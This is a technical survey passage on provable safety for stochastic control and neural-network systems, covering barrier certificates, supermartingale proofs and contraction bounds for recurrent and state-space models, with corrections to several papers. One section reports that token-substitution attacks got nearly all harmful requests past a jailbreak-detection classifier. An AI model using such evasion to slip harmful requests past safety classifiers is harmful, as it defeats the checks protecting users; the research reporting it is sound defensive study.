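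Clark's 2021 journal paper, *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems*, adapted the control barrier functions of the earlier section to random systems. It claimed that a system stays safe for ever with probability one if the expected rate of change of the margin h is at least −h at every safe state. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that this claim is false. Clark himself co-wrote the 2023 paper, which lists five papers that had used the claim.

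Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no controller. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h throughout the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of dropping below zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it is certain to do so eventually. The condition limits how fast h may shrink on average but does not limit its fluctuations.

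The flawed proof uses induction on the times when the margin crosses some level θ. It shows that a bound holds until the first crossing, then until the second, and so on, and it assumes that these intervals together cover all future time. This assumption fails for Brownian motion, because a path that reaches θ crosses it infinitely often within any interval immediately afterward, however short. The crossing times in the proof therefore all coincide, and the induction covers nothing after the first one.

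In discrete time, a similar condition gives only a bound that weakens as the run gets longer. Suppose the expected margin h after one step is at least α times the current margin, with α below 1, and h never exceeds b. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most 1 − α^K h(x₀)/b, a result that Fushimi and colleagues take from earlier work. If α is 0.999 and the system starts with the largest possible margin, this bound is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000, and it approaches 100% as K grows.

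### How hard the controller must push back

To repair the claim, So and colleagues use a function that becomes infinite at the boundary, such as 1/h, and limit how fast it may grow on average. Their proof uses more advanced tools, but Ville's inequality is enough if the expected growth per unit of time is at most a constant c. The quantity 1/h + c(T − t) is then a non-negative supermartingale up to time T. If 1/h starts at 1, the probability that it reaches n by time T is at most (1 + cT)/n. To reach the boundary by time T, 1/h would have to pass every n, which has probability zero. This holds for every T, so with probability one the system never reaches the boundary.

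In terms of h itself, the repaired condition is

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of the margin, σ is the strength of the noise in it, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Near the boundary the right-hand side almost vanishes, so μ must be at least about σ²/h. If σ is 0.1, the controller has to restore the margin at a rate of 0.1 when h is 0.1, at a rate of 1 when h is 0.01 and at a rate of 100 when h is 0.0001. No real actuator can keep this up.

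Even a restoring drift that becomes infinite at the boundary does not guarantee safety unless it grows fast enough. In an example from So and colleagues, the drift is μ = γσ²/hᵖ, with γ positive. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability, although the drift still becomes infinite there. The system never reaches the boundary if p is above 1, or if p is exactly 1 and γ is at least ½. The critical drift is therefore σ²/(2h), half of what the repaired condition requires near the boundary.

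Their lemma also states that in every case where the system never reaches the boundary, it stays some positive distance away forever. This is true only if p = 1 and γ is above ½. For p above 1, their own appendix derives that the margin comes arbitrarily close to zero with probability one, and the formulas there give the same result for p = 1 and γ = ½. In these cases the drift far from the boundary is too weak to carry the system away for good, so the system keeps returning and each time has another chance to come closer than before.

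Brownian motion in a plane is an example with γ = ½, if h is the distance to a fixed point. The path never hits the point, but it eventually comes within a millimetre of it, and later within a micrometre. In three dimensions γ is 1, and the path keeps some positive distance from the point. If a robot needed a millimetre of clearance from a wall, and its distance to the wall behaved like h in the plane, it would never touch the wall but would certainly lose that clearance eventually.

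These results also assume that the controller reacts instantly. A digital controller acts only at separate moments and cannot correct for noise between them. With additive Gaussian noise, the system then has a positive chance of ending each step outside the safe set, whatever the controller does, and if the safe set is bounded, the system is certain to leave it eventually. Fushimi and colleagues cite the refutation to explain why they bound the probability of an exit within K steps instead.

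### Unbounded noise that does no harm

The repaired condition is much easier to meet if the noise fades near the boundary. For example, if σ = 0.2h, then σ²/h = 0.04h, so the drift this term requires shrinks to zero at the boundary instead of growing.

Noise can also fade inside the safe set, as it does for the earlier car with x(t+1) = (0.9 + 0.2z)x(t), where z is Gaussian. At the centre, z is multiplied by zero, so the centre alone is a robust invariant set even though z is unbounded. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this car, because it requires bounded disturbances. Tkachev and Abate's theorem requires only that a small change in position has a small effect on averages of continuous functions of the next position, so it covers the car everywhere in the lane.

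The car never reaches the centre exactly, so a method that requires it to enter an invariant set would never finish. Tkachev and Abate instead surround the absorbing set with a small region from which the risk of ever failing is known to be low. For this car, the certificate x⁶ shows that the risk is at most one in a million from anywhere within 0.1 of the centre. The rest of the lane contains no absorbing set, so the car soon leaves it, either inward or outward. A car that starts at 0.5 and drifts inward typically takes about a dozen steps to reach the small region. Its chance of ever failing from 0.5 is the chance of leaving the lane before coming within 0.1 of the centre, plus at most one in a million. Computing the first of these is in effect a finite-horizon problem, which existing methods can solve approximately.

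This argument fails if even a little noise persists. Suppose a sensor adds an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.001 to the car's position at every step. Then no set inside the lane is invariant, including the centre, so the car is certain to leave the lane eventually, though probably after far more steps than any machine will take.

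## How are infinite-horizon proofs obtained for neural networks?

A certificate reduces safety over all time to conditions on a single step, but researchers still have to find one. If the system's equations are polynomials, a solver can search for a polynomial certificate. A neural network controller is generally not a polynomial and may have thousands of weights, so researchers often train a second neural network to be the certificate, then prove by a separate computation that it meets the conditions.

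### Guess, check and repeat

The work falls to two programs, a *learner* and a *verifier*, which take turns:

1. The learner trains a candidate certificate on a finite sample of states. Its training loss is positive wherever a sampled state breaks a condition.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space, including the states between the samples, for a place where a condition fails.
3. If it finds such a place, called a *counterexample*, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.
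4. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the candidate is a valid certificate. If time runs out first, the answer is unknown.

The proof's validity does not depend on how the learner found the candidate, so poor training can waste time but cannot produce a false proof as long as the verifier is correct. Verifying a candidate is harder than learning one, because the verifier must cover infinitely many states with a finite computation.

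### Controllers with random weights

Lechner and colleagues used this loop for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Their controller draws new weights at every step to compute its action, so the spread of its actions reflects the network's uncertainty. The weights are usually Gaussian, so they can be arbitrarily large, and typically the actions can be too. If the chance of an unsafe action is at least some fixed positive number in every safe state, a violation is certain to occur eventually.

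In one method, the controller samples its network's weights at random and redraws if any weight is more than ε from its mean. The weights then have bounded support, and one can use an invariant set to prove that every run is safe.

The certificate network g defines the candidate set as all states where g(x) ≥ 0. The verifier checks that the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no permitted weights can take the system out of the set from any state in it. This last check is feasible because the networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged, so each unit has two linear modes. If the system's own equations are also piecewise linear, a standard solver can search every combination of modes.

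To find a large safe interval, the program starts with a small ε and increases it until the proof fails or time runs out. Each new attempt begins from the last successful certificate. The table gives the largest intervals proved safe, in standard deviations of the weights, and the running time.

| Task | State variables | Random weights in all layers but the first | Random weights in all layers |
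|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2 (760 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 (40 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 2 (154 s) | 1.5 (225 s) |

Counterexamples were essential. Without retraining on them, the method succeeded for only one of the six controllers, with an interval of 0.2 standard deviations.

Narrow intervals remove much of the uncertainty that a Bayesian network is meant to express. Cutting a Gaussian off at 2 standard deviations from its mean leaves 88% of its spread, but cutting it off at 0.5 leaves only 28%. Rejecting a whole network whenever any weight falls outside its interval would be slow. With 100 independent weights and a cut-off at 2, fewer than 1% of draws would be accepted. Redrawing each weight separately until it falls inside its interval gives the same distribution and is faster.

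The weights are the only source of randomness in these systems. Lechner and colleagues leave random disturbances from the environment to future work, along with a method for showing that a set of weights is unsafe.

### Reaching a target without failing on the way

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, add random disturbances. They train a controller and a certificate together, to prove that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p and no time limit. Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a continuous function V of the state with these properties:

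- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system reaches the target is at most 1 − p. One of the two must eventually happen, because V is never negative and so cannot keep falling by ε on average forever. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least p. For p = 0.9, V must be at least ten times as high at unsafe states as at starting states.

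### Between the points of a grid

The expected next value of V has no simple formula when V is a neural network, so the verifier computes an upper bound on it. For a given state, the verifier divides the range of the disturbance into small pieces, computes an upper limit on V for each piece, and adds these limits weighted by their probabilities. It repeats the calculation at every point of a grid and uses *Lipschitz constants* to cover the states in between. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

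Suppose every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the system's equations. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state has these effects:

- V changes by at most L_V τ.
- The controller's action changes by at most L_π τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f (τ + L_π τ).
- V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π) τ.

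The two changes in V add up to at most τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1). So if V falls by more than τK on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at every state within τ of that point.

For example, suppose a car moves from x to x + u + w, where the steering is u = −0.1x and the push w is 0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The car starts within 0.5 of the centre of the lane, the target is every position within 0.25 of the centre, and the edges are at −1 and 1. V = 2|x| is at most 1 at the start and 2 at the edges, so it can prove a probability of 50%. Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.05 per step on average. Here K = 2 × (1 × 1.1 + 1) = 4.2, so τ can be almost 0.012, and about 90 grid points cover the lane.

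The function V = (2|x|)⁶, held at 64 outside the lane, is 64 times as high at the edges as at the outermost starts, so it proves a probability of 98.4%. (The true probability is 1, since pushes of 0.05 cannot take this car out of the lane.) But the slope of V reaches 384 at the edges, and near the target V falls by less than 0.001 per step on average, so the grid now needs about a million points. A certificate that proves a high probability has to rise steeply between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a steep certificate needs a fine grid, so Žikelić and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises large Lipschitz constants.

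They tested the method on three simulated tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a time limit of three hours. The highest probabilities they proved were 93.3% for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. They also tried training a certificate only for reaching the target and working out a safety bound from it. This gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

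Another test started from controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. The method could not certify any of them unchanged. When it could also adjust the controller, it reached 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum.

### Why the check needs a target

A continuous function V on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, and V cannot decrease on average from a state where it reaches that minimum. The conditions therefore have to exempt some region from the decrease requirement, and they exempt the target.

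The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target. Safety over all time also requires a proof that the system stays safe afterwards, for example by showing that the target is robust invariant. If the system instead kept leaving the target, and each trip back carried a 9.6% risk of failure, the most that the 90.4% bound allows, its probability of surviving ten trips would be about 36%.

Žikelić and colleagues note that with no target and ε = 0, their conditions become those of a stochastic barrier certificate. But the grid check cannot confirm such a certificate, because it requires V to fall by more than τK at every grid point, including the one where V is lowest.

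*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has this problem. It uses almost the same grid check to prove lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever, but its theorem requires V to fall by an average of at least L_V τ at every safe grid point, with no exempt region. The grid point where V is lowest cannot meet this requirement, because V is nowhere lower than its value there by as much as L_V τ. So no certificate that gives a useful bound at any starting state on the grid can pass the check as printed. The paper's infinite-horizon lower bounds need some further justification, such as a separate proof for the region around the lowest point.

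### Bounds from above and below

Zhi and colleagues study controllers with noisy sensors. Their program first looks for a barrier certificate that holds for every possible sensor error, which would prove that the system never fails. If it finds none, it looks for lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is close to zero, it looks for bounds over a limited number of steps instead.

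An upper bound on the probability of staying safe can show that a system is dangerous, which a failed search for a lower bound cannot do. The proof uses a function U, with values between 0 and 1, that at every safe state is at most γ times its expected value after one step, for some γ below 1. While the system is safe, U therefore grows on average by a factor of at least 1/γ per step, but it can never exceed 1. Runs that stay safe forever cannot sustain this growth, so the probability of eventually failing is at least the starting value of U.

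The printed theorem also requires U to be lower at unsafe states than at starting states. No function can satisfy this, because U would then be highest at a safe state, from which it would have to rise further. The bound is correct without this requirement.

For a limited number of steps, they let the expected value of the certificate B rise by up to c per step. If B is at least λ at unsafe states, the chance of failing within T steps is at most (B(x₀) + cT)/λ, where x₀ is the starting state. They also give an exponential bound, which is false for some of the values it allows. Take the earlier lane-keeping car with uniform noise of standard deviation 0.1, starting in the centre, and let B = x². The expected value of B after one step is 0.81x² + 0.01, and the printed formula implies that the chance of leaving the lane never exceeds 5.3%, however large T is, but this car is certain to leave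 eventually. The 5.3% instead bounds the chance that the car is outside the lane at any one step, if it is allowed to return.

They tested their program on four standard control tasks, including a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. For the cart with slight sensor noise, simulations showed no failures, but the program could not find an ordinary certificate. It did find a relaxed certificate, whose conditions involve states up to two steps ahead. With more noise, some simulated runs failed, and the program computed probability bounds instead. All its bounds were consistent with the simulated frequencies.

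The true probability of safety may be anywhere above a lower bound, so a lower bound near zero does not show that safety declines over time, although Zhi and colleagues interpret it as a sign of this. Only an upper bound near zero would establish such a decline. Adding a loss term during training that compares the bound with the safety rate in simulations improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. This does not weaken a proof, because the verifier still has to check the certificate.

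### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs already estimate a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards from each state, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward makes this function a certificate for rules about behaviour over an infinite horizon.

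The delivery robot that must keep returning to its charger receives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger and 0 for each step elsewhere. As the robot gets closer, it waits less time for the same rewards, so their discounted value rises on average. The certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, where V is the value function and γ is the discount factor. W is never negative, and it falls on average until the robot reaches the charger. The proof requires that the robot reach the charger with probability one and that a single upper bound on its expected travel time hold from every state.

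The theorem applies to the exact value function of a controller that already obeys the rule with probability one. A learned approximation would still need a verifier. Abate and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze of 400 cells, where the agent sometimes slips sideways and they could calculate the value function exactly. For each of eight rules, the certificate was valid for a controller that obeyed the rule and invalid for one that did not. They leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

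Proving a rule that only forbids unsafe states doesn't require the value function. The theorem starts from a set of states that the system never leaves, and if this set contains no unsafe states, that is enough to prove safety. The reward is then 1 throughout the set, and W is zero. In the maze, the program finds such a set by listing every state the agent can reach, which is impossible in a continuous space.

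### A proof about a model

A verifier can treat a neural network that predicts the next state like any other function and compute its output bounds and Lipschitz constant. The resulting proof applies to the network's predictions, not to the machine that produced the training data.

To extend the proof to the machine, an engineer needs a bound on the model's prediction error. If the machine's next state is within e of the prediction for every state, action and disturbance, then the expected value of V is at most L_V e higher after a real step than after a predicted one. So if the expected value of V falls by more than L_V e in the model, it also falls on the machine.

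In the lane example, before any allowance for the grid, V = 2|x| tolerates errors of up to 0.025, but V = (2|x|)⁶ tolerates errors of only about two millionths. The certificate that proves the higher probability therefore requires a far more accurate model. As in the earlier proofs with invariant sets, the error bound must hold at every state the proof covers, not just on average.

If the form of the equations is known but some constants are not, one certificate can cover a family of models. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat the unknown constants as extra state variables that never change. The certificate depends on the state and the constants, and its conditions must hold for every combination in a given range. If the real system belongs to the family, the proof applies to it even though its constants are unknown. As with Wabersich and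 Zeilinger's filter, the proof would not cover constants that drift over time.

Their program uses polynomials rather than neural networks, and they tested it on one-dimensional random walks. It divides the range of constants into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, either that some controller reaches the target with probability at least 90% or that every controller leaves at least a 10% chance of missing it. If it can prove neither, it splits the box in two.

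One of its certificates falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step on average. This is enough for a proof in exact arithmetic, but far below the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic that many neural networks use. Such a proof can also fail to apply to the running program if rounding changes the controller's output by more than the proof allows.

Giacobbe and colleagues' betting monitor can check for a mismatch after deployment but may miss a small one. In the earlier example, the robot was assumed to slip with probability 0.25, and the monitor staked half its wealth at every step. If the true probability is 0.28, the certificate's condition is false, but this monitor tends to lose money and will probably never raise an alarm. A monitor that stakes a tenth of its wealth would typically reach the alarm level of 100 after about 2,300 steps. Detecting small errors therefore requires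 small stakes and a long wait, during which the system runs without a valid proof. Even a prompt alarm helps only if the system can still stop or switch to a safe backup.

### What limits the size of the system

The systems in these experiments are small because grids, like finite abstractions, grow rapidly with the number of variables. Suppose each variable lies between −1 and 1 and τ is 0.01. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables, so the spacing along each axis must shrink as variables are added. A grid then needs 100 points for one variable, 40,000 for two and about 3 × 10¹³ for five.

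Methods without a grid can also require a lot of computation. In the search used by Lechner and colleagues, each ReLU unit can double the number of combinations of modes, although a good solver rules out many at once. Training also takes time. Zhi and colleagues report an average of 39 minutes to produce a lower-bound certificate for the cart and pole, which has four state variables.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation of each condition within each cell. The training loss is a weighted sum of these violations, so if it reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells to limit their number, so it does not need the same fine grid everywhere. It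 can also train a controller at the same time as its certificate.

It handles systems in continuous time with Brownian noise and up to five state variables. Kong and colleagues describe five as roughly its practical limit. Among the neural-network results described here, a five-variable system is the largest with a proof covering every state. A recurrent network's hidden state can have hundreds of variables, far more than any of these methods can divide into cells.

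For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with randomly sampled states and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, which makes training a much easier linear problem. This scales to at least ten variables. But it proves only that, with high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a region that random sampling would rarely hit. More samples make this region smaller but don't show where it is. The system may enter the region much more often than random sampling would hit it, for example if the region is around the point where the controller keeps the system. The certificate's bound on the probability of failure is then unproven, however small the region is.

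## When does a recurrent or state-space model keep errors bounded at every sequence length?

For a recurrent network with hundreds of hidden variables, proving that small errors stay small for inputs of any length is often easier than checking a certificate at every state. The errors might come from an inexact model, a noisy sensor or an adversary who slightly alters the input.

### How errors add up

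Run a model twice, once as intended and once with errors, and let d(t) be the distance between the two hidden states after t steps. Suppose each step multiplies the existing distance by at most a and adds at most b. Then d(1) ≤ a d(0) + b, d(2) ≤ a² d(0) + ab + b, and in general, for a ≠ 1,

d(t) ≤ aᵗ d(0) + b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

If a is below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second never exceeds b/(1 − a). The table lists the second term for three values of a.

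| Factor a | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5b | 10b | 10b | 10b |
| 0.999 | 10b | 95b | 632b | 1,000b |
| 1.01 | 10.5b | 170b | 2.1 million b | none |

After ten steps, the factors 0.999 and 1.01 are almost indistinguishable. The upper bound in the last row grows without limit, but this does not prove that the error does.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) defines a model as *contracting* if there are constants K and α, with α below 1, such that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states are always within Kαᵗ times their starting distance after t steps. If K is above 1, the distance may grow at first, but it shrinks at every step when measured in another suitable way.

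*Input-to-state stability* bounds the size of the state along one trajectory. In the standard definition, which *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) restates, the bound is a term that depends on the starting state and fades, plus a term that depends on the largest input. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) uses the incremental version, in which the distance between two trajectories is at most a fading term plus a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. The formula above is the simplest case, with b proportional to that difference.

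A recurrent model can keep its state bounded and still turn a small error into a large one. The one-neuron network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) keeps its state between −1 and 1 after the first step. But if one copy starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, they move to about 0.96 and −0.96 and stay there.

### Bounded error is not yet safety

The lane-keeping car's dynamics, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), are contracting with a = 0.9. Suppose we simulate the car with a learned model that is wrong by at most 0.02 per step. If the simulated and real cars start together and receive the same gusts, they are never more than 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 apart, so the real car stays in the lane if the simulated one always stays within 0.8 of the centre. If the simulated car gets 0.9 from the centre, the real one may be outside the lane.

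Showing that the simulated car keeps this margin forever requires a proof separate from the bound, for example one using a robust invariant set. Contraction can even guarantee a violation, because if one trajectory settles well outside the safe set, all others given the same inputs end up there too.

### A classifier for harmful text

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies the geometric bound to a small classifier that flags toxic comments. The classifier is a linear *state-space model*. It reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state x by

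x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t),

where u(t) is the word's embedding (a list of numbers that represents it) and A and B are learned matrices. A weighted sum of the final state and the last embedding gives a score, and a positive score means "toxic".

An adversary may shift every number in every embedding by up to δ. Thapliyal computes an interval that contains every score the adversary could produce, and certifies a comment if the whole interval lies on the correct side of zero. Here a is the *row-sum norm* of A, the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and b is δ times the same norm of B. To push a below 1, Thapliyal adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to how far a exceeds 1.

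With the penalty, the norm was 0.999, and Thapliyal could certify 59% of correctly classified test comments at δ = 0.0001 and 26% at δ = 0.001. Without it, the norm was 1.091 and the shares were 41% and 0.3%. A typing error changes an embedding by much more than 0.0001 on average, so the certificates at that δ do not cover ordinary misspellings.

The margin matters here too. Correctly flagged toxic comments scored about 0.14 on average, while at δ = 0.001 the interval usually extended 0.11 to 0.18 on either side. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than further work on A.

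Whether errors fade depends on the *spectral radius* of A, the factor per step by which repeated multiplication by A can stretch a state in the long run. Thapliyal states that the interval must grow without limit if the norm of A is 1 or more, but the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) is a counterexample. Its norm is 2 and its spectral radius is zero. It turns any state (p, q) into (2q, 0) and then into (0, 0), so every error vanishes within two steps. If each step adds an error of at most b to each variable, the accumulated error in either variable never exceeds 3b.

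Thapliyal also describes the interval as exact, but it can be wider than the true range. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) rotates the state and shortens it by 15% at every step, so errors fade. Thapliyal's method, however, tracks a separate range for each variable, and these ranges widen by 20% per step because the method ignores that errors in different variables can cancel. In a linear model, the final score is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, so the most it can change is exactly δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Part of the 18-point gap between the two models may therefore come from the method of calculation rather than a real difference in robustness.

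In a sweep over texts of 4 to 128 words at δ = 0.0001, the certified share for the penalised model fell from 99.6% at 4 words to 62.9% at 64 and then levelled off. Thapliyal takes this as confirmation that the interval had reached its final width. With a = 0.999, however, the bound reaches only about 6% of its limit after 64 steps and needs a thousand to reach 63%. The unpenalised model also levelled off, at about 42%, but if its interval had grown by 9.1% per step, it would have been some 260 times as wide at 128 words as at 64, and hardly any certificates would have survived. A simpler explanation for both plateaus is that the classifier has a maximum length of 64 words, so the longer settings may not have tested longer texts. The 42% also contradicts another sweep in the same paper, where the unpenalised model's share is zero by 32 words.

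The proof covers only this linear toy model, as Thapliyal acknowledges. The paper's other classifier, which detects attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests, has two state-space layers and no certificate. It caught 517 of 520 harmful instructions from one public benchmark. But an attacker who replaced up to ten tokens per request got 28 of 30 direct requests past it using only the detector's scores, and all 30 with access to its weights.

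Logistic regression on the average of a prompt's embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as the state-space model did. It is also easy to certify, although Thapliyal argues that only the state-space model offers certification. If every embedding moves by at most δ in each coordinate, so does their average, and the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This bound is the same for every prompt length and does not require contraction.

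### When the model sets its own rate of forgetting

Thapliyal's linear model multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. Mamba, a state-space architecture for language and other sequences, computes a timescale Δ from each input instead. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, study one variable of such a model, whose update is

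h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t), with a(t) = e^(−λΔ(t)).

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target c(t) that depends on the input. When Δ is close to zero, a(t), the weight on the old state, is close to 1 and the state hardly changes. Mamba's formula allows Δ to be arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no single a below 1 that bounds a(t) at every step. Without one, b/(1 − a) gives no useful bound. For one trained model, Humphries and Midgley could guarantee only that Δ stays above about 10⁻²¹.

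They solve this by showing that the new error shrinks along with 1 − a(t). Suppose all targets lie between −M and M, the targets of the two runs differ by at most η, and their timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ. The distance between the runs then satisfies

d(t) ≤ a(t) d(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old distance and E, so two runs that start in the same state are never more than E apart. For example, if the targets are identical and between −1 and 1, and the timescales differ by at most 10%, then E is 0.2. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose distance comes arbitrarily close to 0.095 in this case, so no bound based on the same information could be smaller than 0.095, which is slightly less than half of E.

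The bound is much looser for a whole block of the network. For small two-block models trained on a day of stock-market orders, the bounds on how far each block's output could move hold at every sequence length. But they are more than 100,000 times the largest changes that the study's attacks could produce, which makes them too loose for most applications.

None of these bounds covers a language model that takes its own output as input. A tiny change in the hidden state can change which token the model samples. From then on, the runs with and without that change receive different inputs, and b is no longer small.

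### Verifying a recurrent network without unrolling it

A verifier can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by *unrolling* it, which means chaining together one copy of the network for each time step. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so this works only for short inputs. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) instead look for an invariant, a bound on the hidden state that each step preserves, so that the verifier needs only one copy of the network.

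The running example has a single memory value v, which starts at zero and becomes max(0, v + u) after an input u between −3 and 3. The goal is to prove that the output, which equals the new v, stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that v is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. It holds before step 1 because v is zero, and it holds before every later step because each step adds at most 3. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

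The program finds the slope, here 3, by trial and error. If the verifier finds a step that breaks the proposed bound, the program increases the slope. If the bound holds but does not prove the desired property, the program reduces the slope. When several memory values affect one another, a solver chooses all the slopes together.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that identify speakers. On a small network, it checked a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. They then used six networks of about 220 neurons, with inputs of 2 to 20 steps, to test whether small changes to the input could make the runner-up speaker overtake the network's first choice. The method proved this impossible in 67% of 2,850 cases and left the rest undecided.

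These proofs still cover a stated number of steps. The running example needs that limit, because six inputs of 3 bring the output to 18. But a bound that grows linearly with time can also fail to show that a value stays bounded for all time. If the memory leaks, so that v becomes max(0, 0.9v + u), then v never exceeds 3/0.1 = 30. A bound of the form slope × (t − 1) still needs a slope of at least 3 to cover the first step, so after 100 steps it allows values of at least 300. Jacoby and colleagues report that in their tests the bounds loosened over time, although the neurons' values typically did not grow much. An invariant that does not depend on t, such as v ≤ 30, would remove the time limit.

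### Models that are stable by construction

A designer can also restrict a model so that every possible setting of its weights is stable. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, do this for continuous-time systems that settle at one resting point. One network proposes a velocity f̂(x) for each state x, and another supplies a Lyapunov function V. The model uses the velocity

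f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) × max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / |∇V(x)|²,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. If the proposed velocity already makes V fall at a rate of at least αV, the correction is zero. Otherwise, it removes just enough of the uphill motion. For example, let V = x² and α = 1, and suppose the network proposes a velocity of +1 at x = 1. The corrected velocity is 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −0.5, which makes V fall at a rate of exactly 1. The design of V ensures that it has no other low point where the model could get stuck.

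Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated pendulums. On an eight-link pendulum, an ordinary network's prediction error kept growing over 1,000 steps. The stable model's error grew at first but later fell, because both the simulated pendulum and the predicted one were coming to rest. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) extends the method to systems with a learned controller.

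The theorem assumes continuous time and no disturbances. The guarantee can fail when a computer simulates the model in discrete steps. If the velocity is −3x and the step length is 1, each step turns x into −2x and the simulation diverges. If the real system has two resting points, the model will still settle at a single point, so some of its predictions will stay wrong forever.

The *recurrent equilibrium networks* of Revay and colleagues accept inputs and are always contracting. A network is contracting if a certain matrix built from its weights is positive definite. To guarantee this, the designer starts with an unrestricted matrix X, computes XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity, which is always positive definite, and derives the weights from the result. Ordinary training methods can then adjust X freely.

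A contracting network can estimate a system's state from partial measurements. If it contracts by a factor α per step and its one-step prediction is never wrong by more than ρ, its estimation error eventually stays below a constant times 2ρ/(1 − α), where the constant depends on the distance metric. This result assumes no noise. Like the earlier proofs about learned models, it also assumes that the bound ρ holds at every state.

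Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network, are not automatically stable. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems* (2019) gives conditions on their weights that guarantee input-to-state stability or its incremental version. An engineer can check these conditions after training or enforce them during it. An LSTM that fails them may still be stable. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* relaxes the condition for ordinary input-to-state stability by first bounding the states the network can reach.

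### What stability costs

In a contracting network, the effect of an old input fades at the same rate as the effect of an old error. With a = 0.9, less than 0.003% of the effect remains after 100 steps. With a = 0.999, 90% remains after 100 steps, but only about 0.25% after 6,000. AI agents have overlooked an earlier safety instruction in histories of about 6,000 tokens. To retain such an instruction, a contracting memory would need a value of a even closer to 1, which would increase the error bound b/(1 − a). The network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) can remember one bit forever because it has two stable states, but a network with two stable states is not contracting.

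Mamba can hold information for longer by keeping its timescale near zero. *Sessa* (2026) points out that Mamba preserves long-range memory only if the timescale stays near zero over the whole interval, and the model hardly contracts during that time. The bound of Humphries and Midgley still holds because two runs that start from the same state don't need contraction to stay close. But if the runs start from different states, the initial gap between them may never close.

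The loss of accuracy depends on how strong a guarantee the designer wants. Revay and colleagues trained networks to predict vibrations in an F-16 and limited the networks' *gain*. Gain is the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, each measured as the root sum of squares over the whole run.

| Limit on gain | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| none (contraction only) | 16.2% |
| 100 | 17.2% |
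| 40 | 20.1% |
| 10 | 30.0% |

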